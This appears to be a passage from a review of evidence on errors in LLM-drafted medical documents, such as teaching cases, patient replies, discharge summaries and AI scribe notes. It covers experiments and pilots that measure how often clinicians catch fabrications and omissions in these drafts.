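1. Teachers wrote a prompt for each workplace hazard. It asked for a staged case with an exposure history, symptoms, test results and plausible distractions, and told the model to follow national diagnostic standards.
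2. The model produced 25 drafts, which students couldn't see: six on lead, six on arsenic, seven on hydrogen sulfide and six on lung disease caused by dust.
3. Three teachers of occupational medicine independently reviewed every draft against the diagnostic standards, legal exposure limits and ordinary teaching requirements.
4. Each reviewer counted wrong medical values or thresholds, logical inconsistencies and changes of wording, and noted how long the review took.
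5. The teachers corrected or regenerated faulty material. They checked critical facts by hand, such as lethal doses and absolute contraindications, before approving a case.
6. The researchers averaged the three reviewers' counts for each draft, then averaged the results across all 25.

Every draft needed correction. The average draft had about four errors (1.65 wrong values or thresholds and 2.43 logical inconsistencies) and also needed 3.12 changes of wording. A logical inconsistency might be a worker whose symptoms don't fit the exposure described earlier, which a reviewer who checked only the numbers would miss.

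A reviewer took an average of 18.72 minutes to review and correct a draft. Three reviewers worked on each draft, so the full procedure took about 56 minutes of expert time per draft, or more than 23 hours for the set. Su and colleagues didn't time anyone writing a case from scratch, so they don't claim that the model saved time.

Averaging the counts hides how many different errors the reviewers found. If each of three reviewers finds one error, the average is one, whether they all found the same error or three different ones. The overlap would also help estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six errors in a draft, another finds five, and three of these are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so she presumably caught about half of all the errors. Her five then imply a total of about

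6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together the two found eight, which leaves about two undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, so probably more than two remain. Su and colleagues report no overlap. All three reviewers were also authors of the paper. A second panel reviewing the corrected cases would have been a useful test of how much they missed.

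The audit suits invented cases. Some of the virtual patients may have been based on de-identified excerpts from real records, but nobody compared the drafts with those records, so a changed blood result would pass the audit if it fitted the national standard.

The paper also shows why a source needs to be read as a whole. One sentence in its discussion describes the unreviewed drafts as suitable for direct use in the classroom, presumably because a "not" is missing, while the rest of the paper argues the opposite. A faithful LLM summary of that sentence would mislead teachers into thinking they could skip the review.

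### What learning scores show

Zuo and colleagues tested whether their model-written cases taught as well as cases that clinicians had prepared. The model-written cases were rewrites of real patients' histories, although the paper's title calls them synthetic. Three senior surgeons all had to agree that the two versions of each case were matched and adequate. If the model's version failed, the team had it regenerated instead of editing it. The researchers then randomly assigned 403 medical students and resident doctors to one set of cases or the other. The participants worked through five cases and took a ten-question test immediately afterwards.

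Among the 386 participants in the analysis, those who had read the clinicians' versions averaged 4.95 out of 10, and those who had read the model's averaged 4.61. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the model's cases as no worse if the results ruled out a loss of more than half a point. The results didn't rule that out, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.01 points to a gain of 0.34. The trial therefore didn't show that the model's cases were worse, or that they met the researchers' standard for being no worse.

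It was too small to settle the question, because scores varied much more than the researchers had expected. The number of participants needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / 0.5²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, 1.96 and 0.84 set the chances of a wrong conclusion, and 0.5 is the permitted loss. The planned σ of 1.5 gives 142 per group. The actual σ was 3.35, which gives about 700.

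Participants found the model's versions of the two most complex cases less realistic, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They also read the model's versions about nine seconds faster. The rewrites may have lost some detail, but the researchers didn't compare the lengths of the texts, so the faster reading could equally come from simpler sentences.

Even a conclusive result would have been weak evidence of factual accuracy. Suppose a rewrite changes the pregnant woman's haemoglobin from 98 to 118 g/L, so that she is no longer anaemic. She still has appendicitis and needs an operation, so a student who gives those answers gets full marks on either version. A score can also fall when every fact is right, perhaps because the case is confusing. The surgeons' approval is better evidence, but the surgeons were judging whether the versions matched in diagnosis, key cues and difficulty.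 Zuo and colleagues report no count of factual differences between the versions.

Those five pairs would be ideal for a line-by-line comparison by someone with permission to see the records. The study of rephrased clinical notes in which a current smoker became a former smoker comes closer to such a comparison, but its notes weren't written for teaching. The rate of accidental changes in teaching cases will remain unknown until researchers compare them with their source records.

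Other studies of learning have the same limitation. In Su and colleagues' study, students taught with model-drafted cases that teachers had corrected scored 88.41 out of 100 on a case analysis, compared with 82.51 for students taught with conventional cases. The model-drafted cases also revealed information in stages, which alone may explain the difference. Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, report better grades than in the previous year's class after students generated cases with AI and teachers verified them. They, too, caution against crediting the AI alone.

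Students' ratings can't replace checking cases for clinical accuracy. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* compares students' ratings of the two kinds of scenario, which can show what students like but not whether a dose is right. In Farrag and colleagues' leukaemia study, DeepSeek had the highest average satisfaction, 3.68 out of 5, but only 52.2% of its sessions passed on clinical accuracy and safety. Claude had the lowest satisfaction, 3.11, and the highest pass rate, 77.3%. With four models and about 100 students, the study couldn't exclude a moderate link between satisfaction and quality, but it found no sign that students preferred the more accurate cases.

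## Experiments on whether clinicians and students catch errors

The earlier estimates of how many faulty notes remain after review were based on assumed correction rates of 30% and 90%. Researchers can measure the actual rate by giving people drafts with known errors and counting the errors that remain after review. The experiments that do this with clinical text are small. Related experiments test whether doctors and students accept a wrong answer or suggestion, but don't involve comparing it with a source.

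### Faulty replies to patients

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer messages of the kind that patients send through an online portal. The physicians worked at 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each of them received 18 messages, together with replies that generative AI had drafted, and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the 18 replies contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

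- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a generic answer about stomach viruses, when the patient was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two-thirds of the four errors, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four. At least 13 missed any given error. The average catch rate of one-third is much closer to the pessimistic 30% than to 90%.

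The four errors were about equally hard to catch. Fifteen physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, and the averages imply that 13 or 14 missed each of the others. Physicians caught the emergencies no more often than the typing error, even though much more was at stake.

For each faulty reply, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, roughly four to eight must have edited the reply but left the error in, perhaps changing only the tone or adding a greeting. A clinic that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

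Both published summaries of the experiment describe physicians working from the message and the drafted reply, and neither mentions a patient chart. A chart might have helped with the misspelt medicine. It was probably unnecessary for the two most dangerous errors, those involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, because the warning signs seem to have been in the patients' own messages, which were short and already on the screen.

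Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% believed the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply and 15 called the drafts safe, so at least 14 did both. A doctor's impression that drafts are safe is therefore weak evidence that they are, which matters for pilots that rely on asking users.

The result is hard to apply to notes and summaries for two reasons. First, most of the errors were failures of medical judgement or knowledge, not unfaithful reports of a source. Second, neither summary mentions a comparison group that answered the same messages without a draft. A physician who missed the ketoacidosis may also have missed it unaided. Some unknown part of the two-thirds of errors that got through would have got through anyway. This second problem is much smaller for fabrications, because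 a doctor who writes her own note is unlikely to invent the same X-ray as the model.

### Hospital summaries under a time limit

Discharging a patient she hardly knows is harder for a doctor than answering a message. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) set up a version of this discharge task at NYU Langone Health in New York.

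The researchers randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 that had lasted four to eight days. Each had two hospital course summaries, one written by a physician and one by an LLM built into the hospital's record system. Ten resident physicians had 10 minutes to review a patient's record and three minutes to edit each pair of summaries, without knowing which was the LLM's. They aimed to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of fabrication. Eight hospitalists, senior doctors who specialise in inpatient care, then compared the two edited versions. They also had 10 minutes to review the record and didn't know which version came from the LLM.

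The residents changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. The hospitalists judged the edited LLM versions more complete and about equally concise and cohesive, but found more fabrications in them. The difference was 0.98 points on a 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 3.53, so it was modest on average but varied widely between patients.

Nobody told the residents which summaries came from the LLM, so deference to a machine can't easily explain the extra fabrications, unless they recognised its style. It seems more likely that the LLM's text gave them less reason to intervene. A resident who finds a gap in a colleague's summary goes to the record to fill it and may notice other problems in the process, whereas a summary that already looks complete doesn't prompt her to check the record.

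The experiment also shows why the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality. A resident who overlooks a fabrication edits less than one who removes it. Small and colleagues count the lighter editing in the LLM's favour, and they may be right about much of it, but some could reflect missed errors. The study's measure of how far the edits changed a summary's meaning (2.4% for the LLM's and 4.9% for the physicians') has the same problem, because deleting one false sentence from a long summary changes the total very little.

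Comparing the finished versions doesn't show how many fabrications the residents started with, so it can't give a detection rate. The hospitalists probably missed some fabrications too, since 10 minutes is a short time for a record covering up to eight days.

In their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that the 10-minute limit and the unfamiliar patients may have kept the residents from detecting subtle errors. Three minutes for editing two summaries also looks short, because clinicians in a simulation cited in *For the record* took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a single draft consultation note.

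Subramanian and Rosner also read the result as a sign that LLM drafts could lead doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now. That goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. In ordinary practice, a doctor who has looked after the patient would either write the summary or edit the LLM's draft. In the New York experiment, people who had not looked after the patient edited both kinds of summary. A treating doctor might have recognised a fabricated event that these editors had no reason to doubt.

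### An invented splint

An experiment in Seoul gives some support to that idea. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes by hand for 50 test cases in a simulated record system. An hour later, the physicians edited model-written drafts for the same cases, presented in a different order. The drafts came from a version of Meta's small Llama3-8B model that the hospital's researchers had trained further on medical text and the department's discharge cases.

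An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six physicians removed it. The physicians took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing by hand. A brief check can evidently work when the reviewer already knows what happened to the patient. These physicians had written up the case shortly before, so their position was much like that of a doctor checking a scribe's note soon after the visit.

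Five out of six is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. All six physicians also saw the same error, which involved a splint. Testing a hundred more physicians would have narrowed the interval for that error, but it wouldn't have shown how often doctors catch a different one, such as a changed dose.

The audit also found omissions in six drafts. To judge how much these mattered, Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand, and 21 (58%) lacked them too. They conclude that the items were probably of little importance. Another possible explanation is that doctors and the model tend to overlook the same things.

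The other 15 handwritten notes are more informative, because in each of them a physician had thought the item worth recording. Song and colleagues checked the edited notes for the fabrication, but do not describe checking whether the same physician restored the item when editing a draft that lacked it. That check would be valuable, since most audits find that scribes omit far more than they invent.

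Editing didn't clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know which version was which, rated the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, compared with 4.38 and 4.23 for the edited notes. The edited notes scored higher for conciseness, so the physicians who edited them may have cut true and useful details along with unnecessary ones. These results don't reliably show that editing did harm, because the raters agreed only weakly about correctness and the difference was no longer significant in an analysis of the first cases each rater saw.

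*For the record* reports a more encouraging result for notes from speech-recognition software, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about seven-eighths. But misheard speech often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader can spot without the recording. An LLM's fluent errors lack this clue, so reviewers will probably catch fewer of them.

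### Exam answers from GPT-3.5

The remaining experiments provide only indirect evidence about how well people check a text against its source. Participants instead had to decide whether an answer was medically right, relying largely on their own knowledge or judgement.

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested 148 final-year students at Imperial College London during a revision lecture in January 2024. The students saw ten multiple-choice questions with the answers that GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, had chosen. Half of the answers were wrong. For each question, the students said whether the answer was correct and what information they had needed to decide.

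On the median question, 61% of the students judged the answer correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and 56% judged it correctly and gave a sound justification.

The table below uses the percentages that Waldock and colleagues report for individual questions, sorted by whether GPT-3.5 was right.

| GPT-3.5's answer | Topic and share of students who judged it correctly | Average |
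|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Arrhythmia 83%, breathlessness 80%, weight loss 71%, abdominal mass 63%, haematuria (blood in the urine) 59% | 71% |
| Right | Haemoptysis (coughing up blood) 64%, chest pain 59%, genital ulcer 57%, jaundice 56%, loss of vision 47% | 57% |

The students caught most of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 43% of the right ones. In terms of signal detection, H is 0.71 and F is 0.43, so

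d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.43) ≈ 0.7

c = −½[z(0.71) + z(0.43)] ≈ −0.2

A d′ of 0 would mean that the students couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, so 0.7 is a weak ability to do so. The slightly negative c means they leaned towards calling an answer wrong. These values are rough because the group of students who answered changed from question to question. The share who responded fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and those who stopped may have been the least sure.

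The students in London seemed more suspicious than the physicians in Baltimore and Washington, probably partly because of their instructions. Waldock and colleagues asked the students whether each answer was correct, while the physicians had to deal with a message and had a reply ready to send, which is closer to how people use drafts at work. If so, exercises in which people know they are looking for errors will produce higher detection rates and more needless corrections than everyday review.

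The students also took the test about eight weeks before their final exams, and Waldock and colleagues think they might have done better after finishing their revision. Revision would help them recognise a wrong treatment, but it wouldn't help them notice that a note lists another patient's allergy.

### Wrong suggestions about images and diagnoses

Radiologists can check a suggested reading against the mammogram itself, as a reviewer with a transcript can check a summary. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

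Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. All of them had the image on the screen. However, reading a mammogram requires judgement, and a radiologist can persuade herself that a neighbouring category fits. It is harder to mistake "no chest pain" for "chest pain", so a reviewer who actually looks at the transcript should do better, but getting reviewers to look is difficult.

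The falls in accuracy may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the higher figures come from mammograms read with a correct suggestion, which may have helped, rather than from unaided reading.

A smaller experiment did include unaided reading, and it tested something closer to an omission. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that were visible on the images but that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than an established effect. If it holds for text, a doctor who reads a draft that doesn't mention an allergy would be less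 likely to think of the allergy than one who writes the note herself.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) compared consultations with and without suggestions from an LLM assistant. Thirteen Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some, they saw diagnostic suggestions from the assistant, which was built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models. In the others, the assistant generated suggestions but didn't show them.

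When the leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. Doctors would often have made these errors without the assistant, because the cases were difficult in ways that misled both doctors and software. The 55.8% figure alone therefore overstates how often doctors accepted the assistant's errors. The difference of 17 percentage points between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the odds of matching the wrong suggestion could have been anywhere from slightly lower to about five times as high with the assistant.

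Overall, the assistant helped physicians, who included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, at least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the comparison favored the assistant because the unassisted physicians couldn't consult any references.

### How much experience helps

The New York and Seoul studies both used practising doctors, but only the Seoul study links an individual's experience to a missed fabrication. That link rests on one physician out of six, which is too few to show a pattern. The mammogram experiment is stronger evidence that experience helps, but even very experienced readers chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

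Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found a similar gradient for LLM advice. They recruited 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. For each of five cases, each physician read the admission record and gave a diagnosis. The physician could revise it after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, a late-2024 model, and again after seeing the model's reasoning.

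The less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate with the model's help, but the specialists did not. When the model's list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians often did no better and sometimes did worse. Although they had the record and had already committed to an answer, a wrong list could still lead them to change it.

Experience seems to help because it gives reviewers something to compare the output with. This helps them check diagnoses, but not so much facts about an individual patient. A consultant haematologist knows more than a new doctor about which drugs treat leukaemia, but is no more likely to know whether it was the patient's brother or father who had the disease. The junior doctor who took the history may be better at catching that kind of error, though none of these experiments tested this.

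It is also tempting to treat the one physician who caught all four faulty replies as a model reviewer. Suppose that every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently of the others. The chance of catching all four would be (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, and the chance that at least one of 20 physicians would do so is

1 − (80/81)²⁰ ≈ 0.22

So this could well have happened with 20 equally attentive physicians. A hospital that wants to find its best reviewers would have to test them on many more than four errors.

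### Warnings and training

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) describes a randomised trial of such a warning, in which 186 fourth-year medical students read three patient vignettes with two possible diagnoses each. The researchers expected that the warning might make ChatGPT seem less credible and so change how much of its advice the students took.

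According to the summary in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026), the warning didn't significantly change the students' diagnostic decisions. The students may have ignored the warning, or they may already have discounted ChatGPT's advice so much that there was little left to change. The second explanation is less worrying and has some support from that paper's own survey, in which 75% of 435 Saudi healthcare students acknowledged the risk of inaccurate information.

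A warning appears beside sound and faulty statements alike, so it doesn't show reviewers which ones to check. Even if it worked, it could at most make them more willing to call something wrong, without making them better at telling faulty statements from sound ones. They would also make more needless corrections, as the students in London did when they rejected 43% of GPT-3.5's right answers.

In the trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, planted errors still lowered their reasoning scores. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that the 44 physicians each worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did so in both groups. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six vignettes. Some physicians in that group never saw an error because they didn't consult GPT-4o, so the effect on those who did see one was presumably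 larger than the group's average shows. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### The designs side by side

A dash in the table means no time limit is reported. Detection rates in different rows can't be ranked because the reviewers were doing different tasks.

| Study | Reviewers | Model | Error type | Source access | Time allowed | Detection rate |
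|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues (replies to patients) | 20 primary care physicians | Unnamed generative AI | Misspelt medicine, outdated advice, two missed emergencies | Patient's message; no chart mentioned | — | About 33% of errors |
| Small and colleagues | 10 residents | LLM in the hospital's record system | Fabrications in real drafts | Full record | 10 minutes to read, 3 to edit each pair of summaries | No rate; more fabrications remained than in physicians' summaries |
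| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | Model based on Llama3-8B | One fabricated procedure | Simulated record system | No limit reported; median of 32 seconds taken | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Waldock and colleagues | 148 final-year students | GPT-3.5 | Wrong exam answers | None | — | 71% of wrong answers, with 43% of right answers rejected |
| *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* | 186 fourth-year students | ChatGPT | Diagnostic advice, with or without a warning | Vignette | — | No rate; the warning had no significant effect |
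| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | None (researchers prepared the suggestions) | Wrong mammogram category | Mammogram | — | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Wrong diagnosis | Simulated patient | — | 44% avoided the wrong diagnosis, compared with 61% unaided |

Only the first three rows of the table involve drafts that a doctor would send or file, and they cover 36 reviewers in total. The table's 2026 experiments concern diagnostic advice, so they can't show how many errors doctors miss in a scribe's note.

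### Which way the objections point

Critics of such experiments object that planted errors are much more common than real ones. In the portal study, 22% of the replies were faulty. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. GPT-3.5 had answered half of the exam questions wrongly. Faulty drafts aren't that rare in practice, since the strict 2026 audit found a verified error in 31.3% of scribe notes. But mistakes as dangerous as an overlooked ketoacidosis must be far less common than one in 18.

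This objection makes the results look worse, because people would probably catch a smaller share of errors if there were fewer of them. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and someone who has just caught one error is likely to read the next draft more warily. Biro and colleagues similarly note that most of the drafts in their own experiment were sound, and that this alone may have made the physicians less vigilant.

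To estimate harm, a hospital needs both its own error rate and a detection rate, and these experiments provide only the detection rate. If 10 in 1,000 replies contained a serious error and physicians missed two-thirds of those errors, about seven would reach patients. At the experiment's error rate of 22%, the number would be about 148.

When researchers plant errors, their choice of errors could bias the results in either direction. Planting a temperature of 13.7°C will produce a high detection rate, and halving a paracetamol dose will produce a low one. The New York and Seoul studies avoided this problem by using errors the models had made themselves. However, the researchers couldn't control the number of errors, and the Seoul study had only one.

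Small samples make an estimate less certain but don't bias it. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would miss it runs from 41% to 85%. Even a 41% miss rate would be alarming when the patient is a child with ketoacidosis. The interval doesn't account for the small number of errors tested, and four other errors might have been much easier to spot. Striking results may also be more likely to be published than dull ones, which would make published detection rates too low.

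The best reason to think that doctors catch more errors at work than in these experiments is that the experiments had low stakes. Physicians in the portal study knew that a bad reply would harm nobody. In the cockpit experiments, pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, so a doctor who is responsible for a real child may read more carefully. She may also know the family. In the New York study, unfamiliar patients and artificial time limits would have similarly lowered detection.

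But an experiment also removes some of the pressures of ordinary work. The physicians had set time aside and knew that someone would examine what they sent, neither of which is true of a doctor answering messages at the end of a clinic. In Seoul, the reviewers had written up each case by hand shortly before they saw the draft. A hospital that wanted to save time would not ask them to do this.

Nobody has measured the size of these biases in this setting, so they can't be added up. Their combined effect would have to be large, however, for doctors at work to detect 90% of errors rather than the 33% detected in the portal study. Those doctors would have to catch about 85% of the errors that the physicians in the experiment missed.

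## What happens to drafts in everyday clinical use

Pilots take place in working hospitals and clinics, with real patients and the usual interruptions, so they come closer than experiments to showing how people use drafts. Their main weakness is that the doctors who use the drafts usually also report the errors.

### Hospital summaries at Stanford

In August 2025, Stanford Health Care began a ten-week pilot of an LLM tool called MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California. Every night, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a hospital course summary for each patient from the doctors' notes. The unit's 11 hospitalists received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. François Grolleau and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, and Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes how the pilot worked.

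The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the tool's text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, that 11 could cause mild harm, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. (The Stanford article gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total for 100 drafts to 110.)

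The draft with the most serious rating said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course, and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk. Stanford calls the reviewers independent, while TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes them as two of the investigators.

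Many of the omissions had little to do with the model's writing. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), some of the missing events happened after the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes the model read. In other cases the model didn't identify a detail as important. A more capable model might fix the third problem but not the first two. Reviewers wouldn't find the first two kinds of omission by comparing the draft only with the notes the model used, so they also have to check the rest of the record and anything that happened that morning.

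The 100 drafts weren't a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use. The unused drafts accounted for 43% of discharges but only 12% of the feedback. If physicians ignored some drafts because the drafts were poor, the reported error rates are too low. But a physician might also ignore a good draft because she had already written her own summary.

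The physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but record-system logs showed much smaller savings. Among the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time on summaries during the pilot and two spent more. The largest fall was 2.9 minutes, from a median of 10.7 minutes to 7.8, and it wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that revising a draft felt like less work than writing from scratch. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, but the study had ten pairs of questionnaires and no comparison group, so the tool may not have been the cause.

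April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which wasn't the reason for the admission but was worth telling the family doctor about. The example also shows why such a draft is difficult to check, because a doctor who didn't know about the anaemia would have had no reason to notice if the draft had left it out.

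MedAgentBrief remained in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford turned it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar tool from the supplier of its record system. The pilot's error rates may not apply to the replacement.

### Visit notes at UC Davis

The largest pilot to combine error ratings with data on editing took place at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer. Together they rated 356, or 4.7% of the notes.

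The physician checked each draft for four kinds of problem and graded each one she found from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk), assuming nobody corrected it.

| Problem | Drafts affected | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

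Fabrications were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. Other errors were distortions like those in the invented record of the breathless woman. Drafts attributed a spouse's anxiety medicine to the patient and changed an ECG to an echocardiogram. They also changed an instruction to have blood drawn one week before the next appointment to one to have it drawn in one week.

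Nineteen of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one problem graded 4 or 5. If the same share applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have needed a correction to prevent a risk of serious harm. This estimate is rough because the physicians were early adopters who rated different numbers of notes.

The ratings also depended on what the physicians remembered. The survey defined an omission as information the physicians would have included in their own note, and it did not ask them to consult the recording. They usually rated the draft on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare the notes with transcripts.

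### Errors that users don't report

A doctor can report only the errors she notices. If she never reports a false one, then

reported error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Physicians at Davis reported fabrications in 11.5% of drafts. If they caught two-thirds of the drafts with fabrications, the true rate would be about 17%. If they caught only one-third, roughly the catch rate in the experiment with replies to patients, it would be about 35%. Nobody measured the share they caught, so the survey doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

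A pilot that relies on users' reports mostly counts errors that were unlikely to do harm, and misses the ones that matter most for patients. A doctor can correct an error she reports before signing the draft, but one she doesn't see goes into the record unreported.

User reports probably understate omissions more than fabrications, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Even so, users often report more omissions than fabrications. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but where the physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than fabrication. One of the clearest errors was a distortion, in which a summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of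 a heart valve, as severe. Severe stenosis can be a reason to replace the valve.

Voluntary feedback is much less informative about error rates. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed into an AI scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them, or about one in 107. At Davis, where the researchers asked for ratings, physicians reported a problem in about one draft in three. The health systems and their scribes may differ, but a gap that large must mostly reflect whether physicians were asked for feedback.

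In San Francisco, 415 of the physicians never commented, and one physician wrote 151 of the comments. The researchers used software to sort the comments by topic and removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety. Medication errors then formed the largest group (18.5%). Missing details about sleep medicine came second (17.2%), apparently because one sleep specialist commented often, so the ranking doesn't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as evidence that safety problems exist, without estimating how common they are, and note that physicians may correct errors without reporting them.

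Such comments are still worth collecting because they can reveal errors that an auditor hadn't thought to look for, such as leaving out a sleep centre's telephone number or planning to reduce a medicine without explaining how. But they are a poor basis for saying that a scribe is safe, because a fall in comments could mean that the software improved or that doctors stopped bothering to comment.

### What British GPs say about errors

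Surveys cover more people in less detail. Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in Primary Care*. Only 141 (14%) used an AI scribe, and 86% of those used Heidi Health. Another 39% of the whole sample intended to start soon.

Eighty per cent of users said the scribe reduced the time they spent on documentation, and 55% considered its notes better than standard ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% described the errors they saw as significant to critical. Only 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The other 43% may have left some errors alone because they were trivial, since half of all users described the errors as insignificant or minor. The survey didn't collect any notes, so it can't show whether users judged the severity of the errors correctly.

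GPs thought errors were more common when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language wasn't English (31%). The doctor is also likely to have the most to remember after these consultations. One GP wrote that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". A scribe that turns a tentative diagnosis into a firm one makes the same wrong-status error as in the invented record, and a busy GP may regard it as a matter of style.

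Blease and colleagues suggest that scribes may lead to fewer errors than existing ways of writing notes. They cite American data in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. The comparison is weak because the American patients were looking for mistakes in finished notes about themselves, whereas the GPs gave a general impression of drafts from scribes they had chosen to keep using. Doctors who had tried a scribe and given it up because of its errors would have counted as non-users.

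### A record-system tool in seven hospitals

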